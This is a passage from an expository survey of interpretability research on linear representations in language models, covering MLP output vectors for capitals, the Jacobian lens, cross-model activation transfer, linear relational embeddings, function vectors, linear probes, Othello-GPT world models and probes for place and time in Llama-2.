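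Adding this output, a vector o, to the residual stream turns an activation favouring "Poland" into one favouring "Warsaw". If countries and capitals form parallelograms, the same vector should turn "China" into "Beijing". Merullo and colleagues tested this on texts that contain no hint of capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". GPT-2 Medium predicts "China" next. When they replaced the MLP output at each of layers 18 to 23 with o, "Beijing" became the top prediction.

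They did the same for two other tasks: capitalising a word ("silver" to "Silver") and putting a verb into the past tense. The data covered 248 countries and territories, 200 prompts about coloured objects and 1,567 verbs. For each task, they took the vector from a single prompt and applied it to all the other words.

| Task | Target became the top token | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
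| World capitals | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalising | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The vector often raised the correct answer's rank without putting it first. The correct capital, for example, rose from roughly 10th place to 3rd. When the method failed on capitals, the top token was usually still the country, but sometimes it was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. We would expect wrong cities if o contributes "capital city" and the rest of the activation has to supply the country.

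Reversing the sign of the capitalising vector reverses its effect, as it should if features add. On the coloured-objects task, removing the MLP layers in the top third of the network cut accuracy from 41 percent to 4.5 percent. Replacing those layers with the vector brought accuracy back up to 29.5 percent. Replacing them with its negative made the model write lower-case letters and reduced accuracy to zero.

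One fixed vector works for many countries, which suggests that GPT-2 Medium does part of this task by simple addition, even though an MLP layer is nonlinear and could in principle compute each capital separately. However, Merullo and colleagues had to replace several MLP layers at once, and they suspect that the model normally builds up the change over several layers rather than in one.

The finding is also limited in scope. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the capitalising vector worked very well, but the other two were less effective. Among six further tasks, the mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, which also suit word2vec. The mechanism matters only when the model has to recall the answer. When the prompt already contained the capital city, attention could copy it, and removing many of the MLP layers did little damage.

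### Word vectors for the intermediate layers

The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. This works reasonably well in late layers but produces mostly noise in early ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for the layers between the intermediate activation and the final one, which gives every token a vector at every layer.

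Suppose we change the activation at layer 15 by a small vector δ. The final activation changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each final coordinate changes per unit change in each coordinate at layer 15. Leaving aside the normalisation just before the unembedding, the score of a token with unembedding vector u therefore changes by

u · (Jδ) = (Jᵀu) · δ

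The vector Jᵀu measures how a small change at layer 15 affects the token's score. J varies from text to text because the network is not linear, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 texts. Within each text, they also average over the position where the change is made and over the positions where its effect is measured, which run from that position to the end of the text. They do this because a model may represent a concept at one position and output the word for it much later. They call the method the Jacobian lens. Its vector for a token is the token's unembedding vector multiplied by the transpose of the average Jacobian. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

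To swap one concept for another, they write the activation as a multiple of each concept's vector plus a remainder orthogonal to both, then exchange the two coefficients. For example, let v_France = (1, 0, 0), v_China = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation be (3.3, 0.4, 2). This is 3 v_France + 0.5 v_China plus the remainder (0, 0, 2). After the swap it is 0.5 v_France + 3 v_China plus the same remainder, or (2.3, 2.4, 2).

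### How often the answer follows

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It doesn't contain the word "spider", but the lens vector for "spider" is strongly active in the intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector at all positions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" in the same way across prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time.

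These were favourable examples. The overall rates were lower, and they depend on what counts as a success:

| Test | Model | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model thinks of an item in a category and names it | Sonnet 4.5 | new item among the five likeliest words | 88% |
| 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step | Haiku 4.5 | new answer is the likeliest | 54% |
| The same 50 questions | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | new answer is the likeliest | 70% |
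| 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question | Sonnet 4.5 | new answer is the likeliest | 40% (76 swaps) |
| The same swaps at double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | new answer is the likeliest | 53% (101 swaps) |

The 88 percent figure comes from the easiest test, in which the model only has to name the concept. The lens vectors are by definition the directions that make it do so. The other tests require more than naming the concept. There is no obvious reason why a vector derived from the tendency to say "China" should make the model answer "Beijing", unless later layers also use that direction to look up facts about the country.

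Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the vector for "spider" simply contains some of the vector for "8" by swapping the answers themselves at various depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

Swaps failed mainly when the original concept's lens vector was already weak. They worked most reliably for countries and least reliably for number words. Either the model does not use these directions to handle small numbers, or its representation of a number does not align with the vector for the corresponding word.

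Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens vectors with a more conventional concept vector. They asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They split the result into a combination of up to 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. Yet when they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the naming test, swapping the lens part succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

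Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast for 90 questions with an unstated step. Swapping the lens part changed the answer to the intended one in 61 percent of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when they held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so even the remainder's effect depended largely on those directions. Most of what an average over activations captures about a concept therefore has little effect on these answers.

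A further experiment shows that the lens vectors, too, are only part of the representation. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in its language. After the lens vector for "Spanish" was swapped for the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently has other information about the language and uses it for writing. Whether it "uses the Spanish direction" therefore depends on the task.

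The paper compares the lens vectors to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, a theory in which the brain makes a few contents available to many processes at once. This comparison can make the method seem newer than it is. Reading activations with the unembedding comes from the logit lens, and the tuned lens added a fitted linear map for each layer. Hernandez and colleagues had averaged Jacobians to describe relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. Li and colleagues had used the logit lens to find the unstated step in a question and changed the answer by intervening on it. Gurnee and colleagues cite all of this work and acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. Their contributions are to average the Jacobian for the whole vocabulary over a broad set of texts and to test the resulting vectors on a much wider range of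 tasks.

The swaps are good evidence that models use some directions in the same way across many contexts, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Needing a different vector for each question about France would have counted against the hypothesis. Some of the swaps may have failed because they are large changes, while the Jacobian describes small ones. The method also covers only concepts with a one-token name, and it can't show how a model binds several concepts together.

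### One model's France in another model

These experiments all stay within one model. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Plato's Key* whether one model can use an activation from another. The title refers to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality.

In one experiment, a recipient model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researchers take the activation at "France" from a donor model, transform it, and substitute it for the recipient's activation at "Germany". The transfer has worked if the recipient now answers "Paris". They replace only one activation at one layer, and the recipient's later layers have to retrieve the answer from its own weights.

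The transformation is

z′ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

where z is the donor's activation, μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of donor and recipient, R is a rotation and s is a single number. Cheng and colleagues choose R to bring the donor's activations as close as possible to the recipient's for the same subjects, and s to match their overall spread. (R may also include a reflection, or connect spaces with different numbers of dimensions.) Both have closed formulas, so there is no training by trial and error. Fewer than 5,000 facts that both models know are enough to fit them.

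The test used 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and 8,800 facts in 16 relations such as capitals and authors. No subject in the test facts appeared in the facts used for fitting. Accuracy ranged from 34 to 46 percent across the pairs, with a median of 41. Putting in the recipient's own activation for "France" gave 55 percent, so the rotated activation was about three quarters as effective as the real one. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2 percent.

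More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. A small neural network trained to convert the activations was significantly worse in 11 of the 20 pairs and better in only one. Ridge regression, which can fit any linear map but penalises large weights, was also worse in 11 and better in one. After Cheng and colleagues rescaled its output, it was worse in only 3 pairs and better in 4, so much of its disadvantage came from the size of the vectors it produced. A flexible map may also need more than 5,000 examples. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that the true relation between the models is exactly a rotation.

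A rotation preserves all angles and relative distances, so the representations of thousands of countries, people and books must have nearly the same geometry in separately trained models. Rotating from model A to model B and then to model C kept a median of 99 percent of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C.

If features are directions, and different models learn the same features, we should expect some agreement of this kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) develops this idea using a statistical version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation consists of signal, bias and noise. In that account, the same inputs are close to each other in different strong models, though the models' overall geometry may differ.

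*Plato's Key* shows that a linear map can connect two models' activations, but this is compatible with almost any arrangement of the individual features. A rotation preserves every shape, including parallelograms. If one model placed the days of the week on a circle, the rotation would map them to a circle in the other model.

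## Are relations and tasks also linear?

Adding a fixed vector is the simplest linear way to get from "France" to "Paris". A more general linear map also multiplies the activation by a matrix. Let s be the activation at the subject ("France") and o the activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The relation is linear if one matrix W and one offset b give

o ≈ Ws + b

for every pair. A fixed offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged.

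The matrix matters when several subjects share an object. Suppose the first coordinate stands for playing the trumpet, the second for playing the guitar, and the third for a musician's birthplace. Miles Davis is (1, 0, 3), Louis Armstrong is (1, 0, −2) and Cat Stevens is (0, 1, 1). The offset from Miles Davis to "trumpet", at (1, 0, 0), is (0, 0, −3). Adding the same offset to Louis Armstrong gives (1, 0, −5) instead of "trumpet". A matrix that sets the third coordinate to zero takes both Davis and Armstrong to "trumpet", and takes Stevens to "guitar", at (0, 1, 0).

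Such a map amounts to one linear probe for every possible answer. If u is the unembedding vector of "trumpet", the score for "trumpet" is u · (Ws + b), which equals (Wᵀu) · s plus a constant. A change of coordinates can alter the angles between feature directions, but it doesn't affect whether such a map exists, because adjusting W compensates for it. *All or None* (2024) makes this formal by showing that, under suitable conditions, a relation is linear either in all models that give the same next-token probabilities or in none of them.

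### Taking the matrix from the model

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for these maps in GPT-J, using 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. They took s from an intermediate layer at the subject's last token, and o from the last layer at the end of a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". Everything the model computes in between is a nonlinear function F, with o = F(s). Near a known subject s₀, a smooth function is close to its tangent:

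F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian at s₀. Multiplying out gives W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight subjects and called the result a linear relational embedding, after a method that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2000. The averaged matrix changed the output too little, so they multiplied it by 2.25. This raised the map's average agreement with GPT-J from 43 to 59 percent.

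They call this agreement faithfulness and measure it as the share of subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top token, counting only facts that the model gets right. In 48 percent of the relations, the map matched the model for a majority of subjects. Faithfulness was 93 percent for superlatives (big, biggest), 84 percent for capitals and about 41 percent for people's occupations. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies.

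A fixed offset estimated from eight examples was less faithful for every type of relation. This is consistent with the earlier finding that one MLP output can change the model's prediction from a country to its capital for many countries. That vector acts in late layers, on an activation that already favours the country's name, whereas the offset here has to turn an intermediate layer's activation into the last layer's. Ordinary linear regression also did worse, but eight examples are far too few to fit a matrix with millions of entries.

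To test whether the model's answer depends on what the map reads, Hernandez and colleagues ran it backwards. They computed the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar",

Δs = W⁻¹(o_guitar − o_trumpet)

and added it at "Miles Davis". (They used an approximate inverse that ignores the directions W nearly erases, because a full inverse would magnify the noise in them.) GPT-J then continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Averaged over relations, such edits made the intended answer the most likely one in 81 percent of cases. They chose the layer and the rank of the inverse separately for each relation to maximise this score, which they call causality.

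The map can also recover a fact that the model doesn't output. After a prompt that twice states that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J repeats "Oslo". On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top token was the true answer 2 percent of the time. Applying the relation's map to the activation at the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54 percent of the time.

### Why some relations fail

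Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model finds a company's chief executive by a nonlinear computation, perhaps because there are too many possible names to encode linearly at one layer. Lee and colleagues more cautiously list this relation as "representation not found". Their caution is justified because a Jacobian averaged over eight examples can miss linear structure.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, provide evidence that some relations are linear. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B about the language, tense, subjectivity and truth of thousands of sentences. Then they trained a linear classifier to predict the model's answer from its activation on the sentence without the question. For Llama, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and misses) was 0.98 on language and above 0.90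 on tense and truth. The Jacobian method scored nearly as well only on truth. However, the classifier had thousands of training examples and chose among at most 20 answers. It could not be trained the same way to predict companies' chief executives, because almost every company has a different one.

### How often the model saw the pair

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, propose another explanation, which is that a relation becomes linear when its subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. They studied about two dozen factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose developers have published the training data and intermediate versions. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject-object pair appeared in the same training sequence at eight points in training, between 41 billion and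 2 trillion tokens.

Average co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score. Above a certain count, relations consistently scored more than 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Some relations below the threshold also had good maps. The larger models seem to need fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish this.

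The threshold held early and late in training, so the total amount of training doesn't explain the pattern. The quality of the maps also helps predict how often a term occurs in the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo to estimate this frequency, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65 percent of objects, compared with 42 percent for a regression that used only the model's log probabilities and accuracy. For pairs of terms, the advantage over guessing the average was much less consistent.

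None of this shows that frequency causes linearity. Testing that would require training models on data that differ only in how often certain facts appear, which Merullo and colleagues say was too expensive. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, and frequency also makes the model more accurate. Accuracy and linearity do not always go together, however. When given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, but the causality score was only 44 percent. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average.

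The correlation was weaker in a later replication. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness varied over a similar range, from 5 percent for chief executives to 88 percent for capitals. It had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Merullo and colleagues, because the replication counted by whole document and used a different score.

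One of their side results is better evidence for an effect of frequency. It compares subjects within a single relation, so the type of relation can't explain any difference between them. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city and for which the model could name both cities. The map gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they added, which appear less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave Paris. These samples are small, so the evidence is still limited.

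### What the subject brings to mind

Rohweder and colleagues think the deciding factor is how prominent the answer is in the subject's representation. They adapted the Jacobian lens by taking the Jacobians at other entities of the same type in the neutral prompt "X is known for". They applied these Jacobians to the differences between the subject's activation and those of the other entities, averaged the results, and checked how highly the average ranked the model's answer to the actual question. This ranking uses no information about the relation, yet its correlation with faithfulness was 0.74. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in three of those the plain logit lens correlated more strongly with faithfulness.

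Prominence can't be the whole explanation. Relations with hundreds of possible answers, including fathers, mothers and chief executives, did worse than the ranking predicted, while those with few answers did better, since a map can be right about which of two genders a person is even if nobody is known mainly for their gender.

Scoring only the first token also inflates some results. For the relation between people and their universities, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always produces this word would score fairly well. The relations linking presidents to their birth and election years initially scored 100 percent because the first token was a space. After a correction, they scored 74 and 79 percent.

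Another experiment separates the contributions of the matrix W and the offset b. For the same 22 countries, the capital map gave 12 correct capitals. Replacing its matrix with the one from the largest-city map also gave 12, while using a matrix from a prompt about currencies gave 6. The offset alone gave none. The offset therefore largely specifies "capital", while the matrix extracts information about the country, some of which matrices for other relations can also extract.

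### One vector for a whole task

Language models can also infer a relation from examples, an ability known as in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, big → small, light →", a model will usually continue with "dark". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) argues that the model compresses the examples into a single vector, which then determines what it does with the new word.

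One can test this by moving the vector into a prompt without examples. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes a version of this procedure for the task of copying the first of two terms. The experimenter takes a vector from the activations at a given layer on 100 prompts of 60 examples each. They then give the model a query without examples, replace the activation at the final "=" sign with the vector, and measure accuracy. Repeating this at every layer shows which layer gives the highest accuracy.

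In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a more effective vector from individual attention heads. They gave GPT-J prompts in which each word was paired with a random answer, so the examples no longer demonstrated a task. Then they replaced each head's output in turn with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Of the 448 heads, the ten with the largest effect mostly attend to the answers in the examples. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task.

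They added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, French translation, past tenses and plurals. It covers only words the model got right when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Random partners | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
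| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

By comparison, adding the whole layer's average activation raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5 percent. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 68 percent of the time with the antonym vector and 0.3 percent of the time without it.

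A function vector for antonyms is a fixed vector that works for both words in a pair because the layers after it compute the antonym. A fixed offset, like the one from "king" to "queen", could not do this alone, because antonymy is symmetric and adding the same offset again would not lead back to the first word. Consistent with this, the function vector has little effect when added in late layers, where few layers remain. A direction therefore represents the task, but carrying it out can still require nonlinear computation. Linear relational embeddings rest on the stronger claim that the step from subject to object is itself approximately linear.

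Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors can, to some extent, be added to produce a vector for a combined task. It is less clear why the vectors form. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests whether these vectors still work when the wording changes. It uses 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =". Taking the vector from one template and testing it on another gives 56 combinations for each task and model, or 4,032 in total. Nadaf computes each vector as the difference between the mean activations on prompts with correct examples and on prompts with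 incorrect ones, without selecting attention heads.

When the template stayed the same, accuracy varied widely between tasks and models:

| Task | Lowest of six models | Highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | 84.5% | 100% |
| Past tense | 82.3% | 98.2% |
| English to Spanish | 79.8% | 90.5% |
| Antonym | 73.8% | 88.0% |
| Object to colour | 35.8% | 72.0% |
| First letter | 35.8% | 77.7% |
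| Country to capital | 24.0% | 98.2% |
| Synonym | 13.7% | 67.5% |
| Hypernym (dog, animal) | 8.5% | 90.2% |
| Capitalise | 3.0% | 86.5% |
| Reverse the word | 2.8% | 39.3% |
| Flip the sentiment | 4.5% | 19.8% |

These figures are averages over templates at the best layer and strength, so they are somewhat optimistic. Changing the template usually reduced accuracy only slightly. In the base version of Llama, accuracy fell from 66.5 to 63.2 percent for capitals, and the largest drop, for Spanish, was from 83.3 to 65.6 percent. However, the vectors from a task's eight templates did not always share a direction. One axis accounted for more than 70 percent of their variation for antonyms and plurals, but less than half for colours, first letters and hypernyms.

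Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens could read the answer but steering failed. There were more tasks where steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer. For capitals in base Llama, steering reached 88 percent accuracy at its best, while the correct token was among the logit lens's top ten in at most 5.6 percent of cases at any layer. Nadaf concludes that function vectors contain instructions for a computation rather than the answer. When the logit lens was applied to the vectors themselves, the top tokens were mostly gibberish, even when steering was over 90 percent accurate.

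This opposite pattern is much less common than the paper's title suggests. With a threshold of 10 percent for both methods, the 72 combinations of task and model divide as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

One of the ten cases, hypernyms in base Llama, had an average steering accuracy of only 8.5 percent, which is below the threshold.

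The comparison also favours steering. Nadaf took the main logit lens readings from the model without the vector and required the correct token to come next, but for most tasks counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The 5.6 percent for capitals came from the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered model rarely ranked the answer among its ten most likely next tokens, so the low reading there is little evidence about hidden information. When Nadaf added the vector, the readings barely changed in Llama and Gemma, but for colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral they rose from 1.2 to 91.8 percent.

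The logit lens is also a weak test of whether an activation contains the answer, especially in layers 2 to 8, where Nadaf's vectors were most effective. A linear probe can learn whatever direction the answer lies along at a given layer, so it may find an answer that the logit lens misses. Nadaf avoided trained methods because they can find information in a form that the model can't use.

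## Can a linear probe read features from activations?

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to examine image-recognition networks. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to name the object in the picture. They compared these classifiers to thermometers because they take readings at many points in the network without affecting it.

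In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent after the last block of layers. The later layers can't contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do, but they rearrange it so that a weighted sum can extract what previously required a complicated function. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a piece of information is at a given layer.

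### Building a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's layer 15 encodes that a text is French. We run the model on a few thousand French and English texts and save the layer 15 activation h at one token of each. This is usually the last token, since its activation can depend on everything before it. We label the French texts y = 1 and the English ones y = 0, and set part of the data aside for testing. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a text is French as

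p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

where w is a vector of weights and c is an offset. Training chooses w and c to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training texts and is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The last term penalises large weights, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. This function has no local minima in which training could get stuck.

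If the feature is a quantity, such as the year of a song, we can use ridge regression instead. Let A be a matrix with one activation per row, and Y the list of years. Ridge regression minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the best weights have a closed formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The penalty and the test data are necessary because a probe has one weight per activation coordinate. With 4,096 weights and only 1,000 training texts, some weighted sum will fit almost any labels, including random ones, so only results on texts outside the training data count as evidence.

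Researchers often measure probes for yes-or-no features by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For quantities, they usually report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

### Two methods, two directions

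A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the English texts from that of the French ones. This difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, needs no training, but it can be a very different direction from the one logistic regression finds.

For example, let the French feature add (2, 0) to an activation, and let each degree of informality add (1, 1). We take three texts in each language, with informality −2, 0 and 2. The average English activation is (0, 0) and the average French one is (2, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). With a weak penalty, logistic regression instead finds a direction close to (1, −1).

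| Text | Activation | Dot product with (2, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, formal | (−2, −2) | −4 | 0 |
| English, neutral | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| English, informal | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| French, formal | (0, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| French, neutral | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| French, informal | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |

With the difference of means, informal English scores higher than formal French, and no threshold classifies more than four of the six texts correctly. The direction (1, −1) is orthogonal to informality, so the differences in informality that cause these errors don't affect its scores, and it classifies all six correctly.

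The difference of means is the better choice for steering. Adding it, (2, 0), to the activation of the neutral English text gives exactly the activation of the neutral French one. Adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), gives the activation of a French text that is also somewhat formal, because (1, −1) = (2, 0) − (1, 1). In the terms of Garg and colleagues, the difference of means has recovered the representation vector, and logistic regression has recovered the probe vector. The difference of means recovers the representation vector here only because the data are balanced. If all the French texts had been informal, it would have been (4, 2), which mixes the two features.

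The difference of means can also be converted into a direction close to the one logistic regression finds. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a variant that multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary. This is equivalent to the classical method of linear discriminant analysis. In the example, each language's texts lie exactly on a line, so the covariance matrix within a language has no inverse. Adding 0.1 to its diagonal entries makes it invertible, and the result points along (1, −0.96), almost the same direction as logistic regression gives.

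### Probing for a board the model never saw

A probe is easier to check on a model of a board game than on a model of text, because a game has a definite state after every move, while it is hard to say what a language model should represent about a text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue records of Othello games.

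In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT has 8 layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it the board or the rules.

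The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that start with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, only a little better than the 27 to 29 percent for linear probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified just 1.7 percent at the model's seventh layer. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25 percent on the untrained network, so the probe could not simply have worked out the board from the moves. They concluded that the model's representation of the board was "nonlinear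 in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
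| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most likely state for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8 percent accuracy. Some of the linear probe's remaining success with colours presumably comes from empty squares, which have the same label in both sets.

Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" makes sense in hindsight, because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever player is moving. The model can apply this single rule on every turn, whereas encoding discs as black and white would require a separate rule for each player. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

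Both groups tested whether the model uses the board. In each of 1,000 positions, they changed one square in the model's activations and compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves in the altered position. They counted each illegal move in the top N, and each legal move missing from it, as an error.

Li and colleagues edited the activations by gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output changed to the new colour. Nanda and colleagues just added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to change a disc's colour, or of the "empty" direction to remove the disc.

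| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a fixed vector thus worked at least as well as optimising separately for each position. Li and colleagues also tried gradient descent on positions that can't arise in a legal game, where it reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the legal moves in these positions, so it must be computing them from the board.

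Both methods required editing several layers. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour. The later layers apparently still had access to the earlier moves and used them to correct the board.

The model also uses more than the board. Nanda and colleagues often found that, late in the game, the model's top moves were all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, a simpler rule may be enough. Yet flipping discs still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the model seems to combine several methods.

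*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives an example of information that linear probes can read but the model doesn't use. A version of Othello-GPT with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger versions, but changing the board in those activations did not change the model's moves to match. A version with four layers and one head did use the board.

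### The choice of feature decides the verdict

Both studies used the same network, but changing the labels turned it from an apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis into one of the best examples of it. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

They give the example of a model that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between them. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description is arguably more natural because the law of gravity uses squared distance, but the activations alone can't show which description is right.

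Redefining the features can make it too easy to defend the hypothesis against contrary evidence, as with the invented "French slang" feature. The change from colours to "mine" and "yours" is better justified because it is simple, follows from the rules of the game, and led to a correct prediction about interventions.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Many features are continuous, unlike the choice between black and white. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a weighted sum of activations can recover where a place is or when something happened. They assembled six datasets of between 19,838 and 39,585 entries each. Three cover places in the world, the United States and New York City. The other three cover historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication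 dates.

They ran each name through the model, saved the activation at its last token, and fitted a ridge regression at every layer. Accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and the Llama-2 models did much better than the Pythia models, which were trained on far less text. The table gives test R² at 60 percent of the network's depth, along with the results of an MLP probe with 256 neurons.

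| Dataset | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | MLP, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, so the model evidently retrieves this information without being asked. Putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced accuracy. For headlines, reading the activation at a full stop added after the headline worked better than at the last word. The model may store a summary of the sentence there.

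### Does the model have a map or a list of countries?

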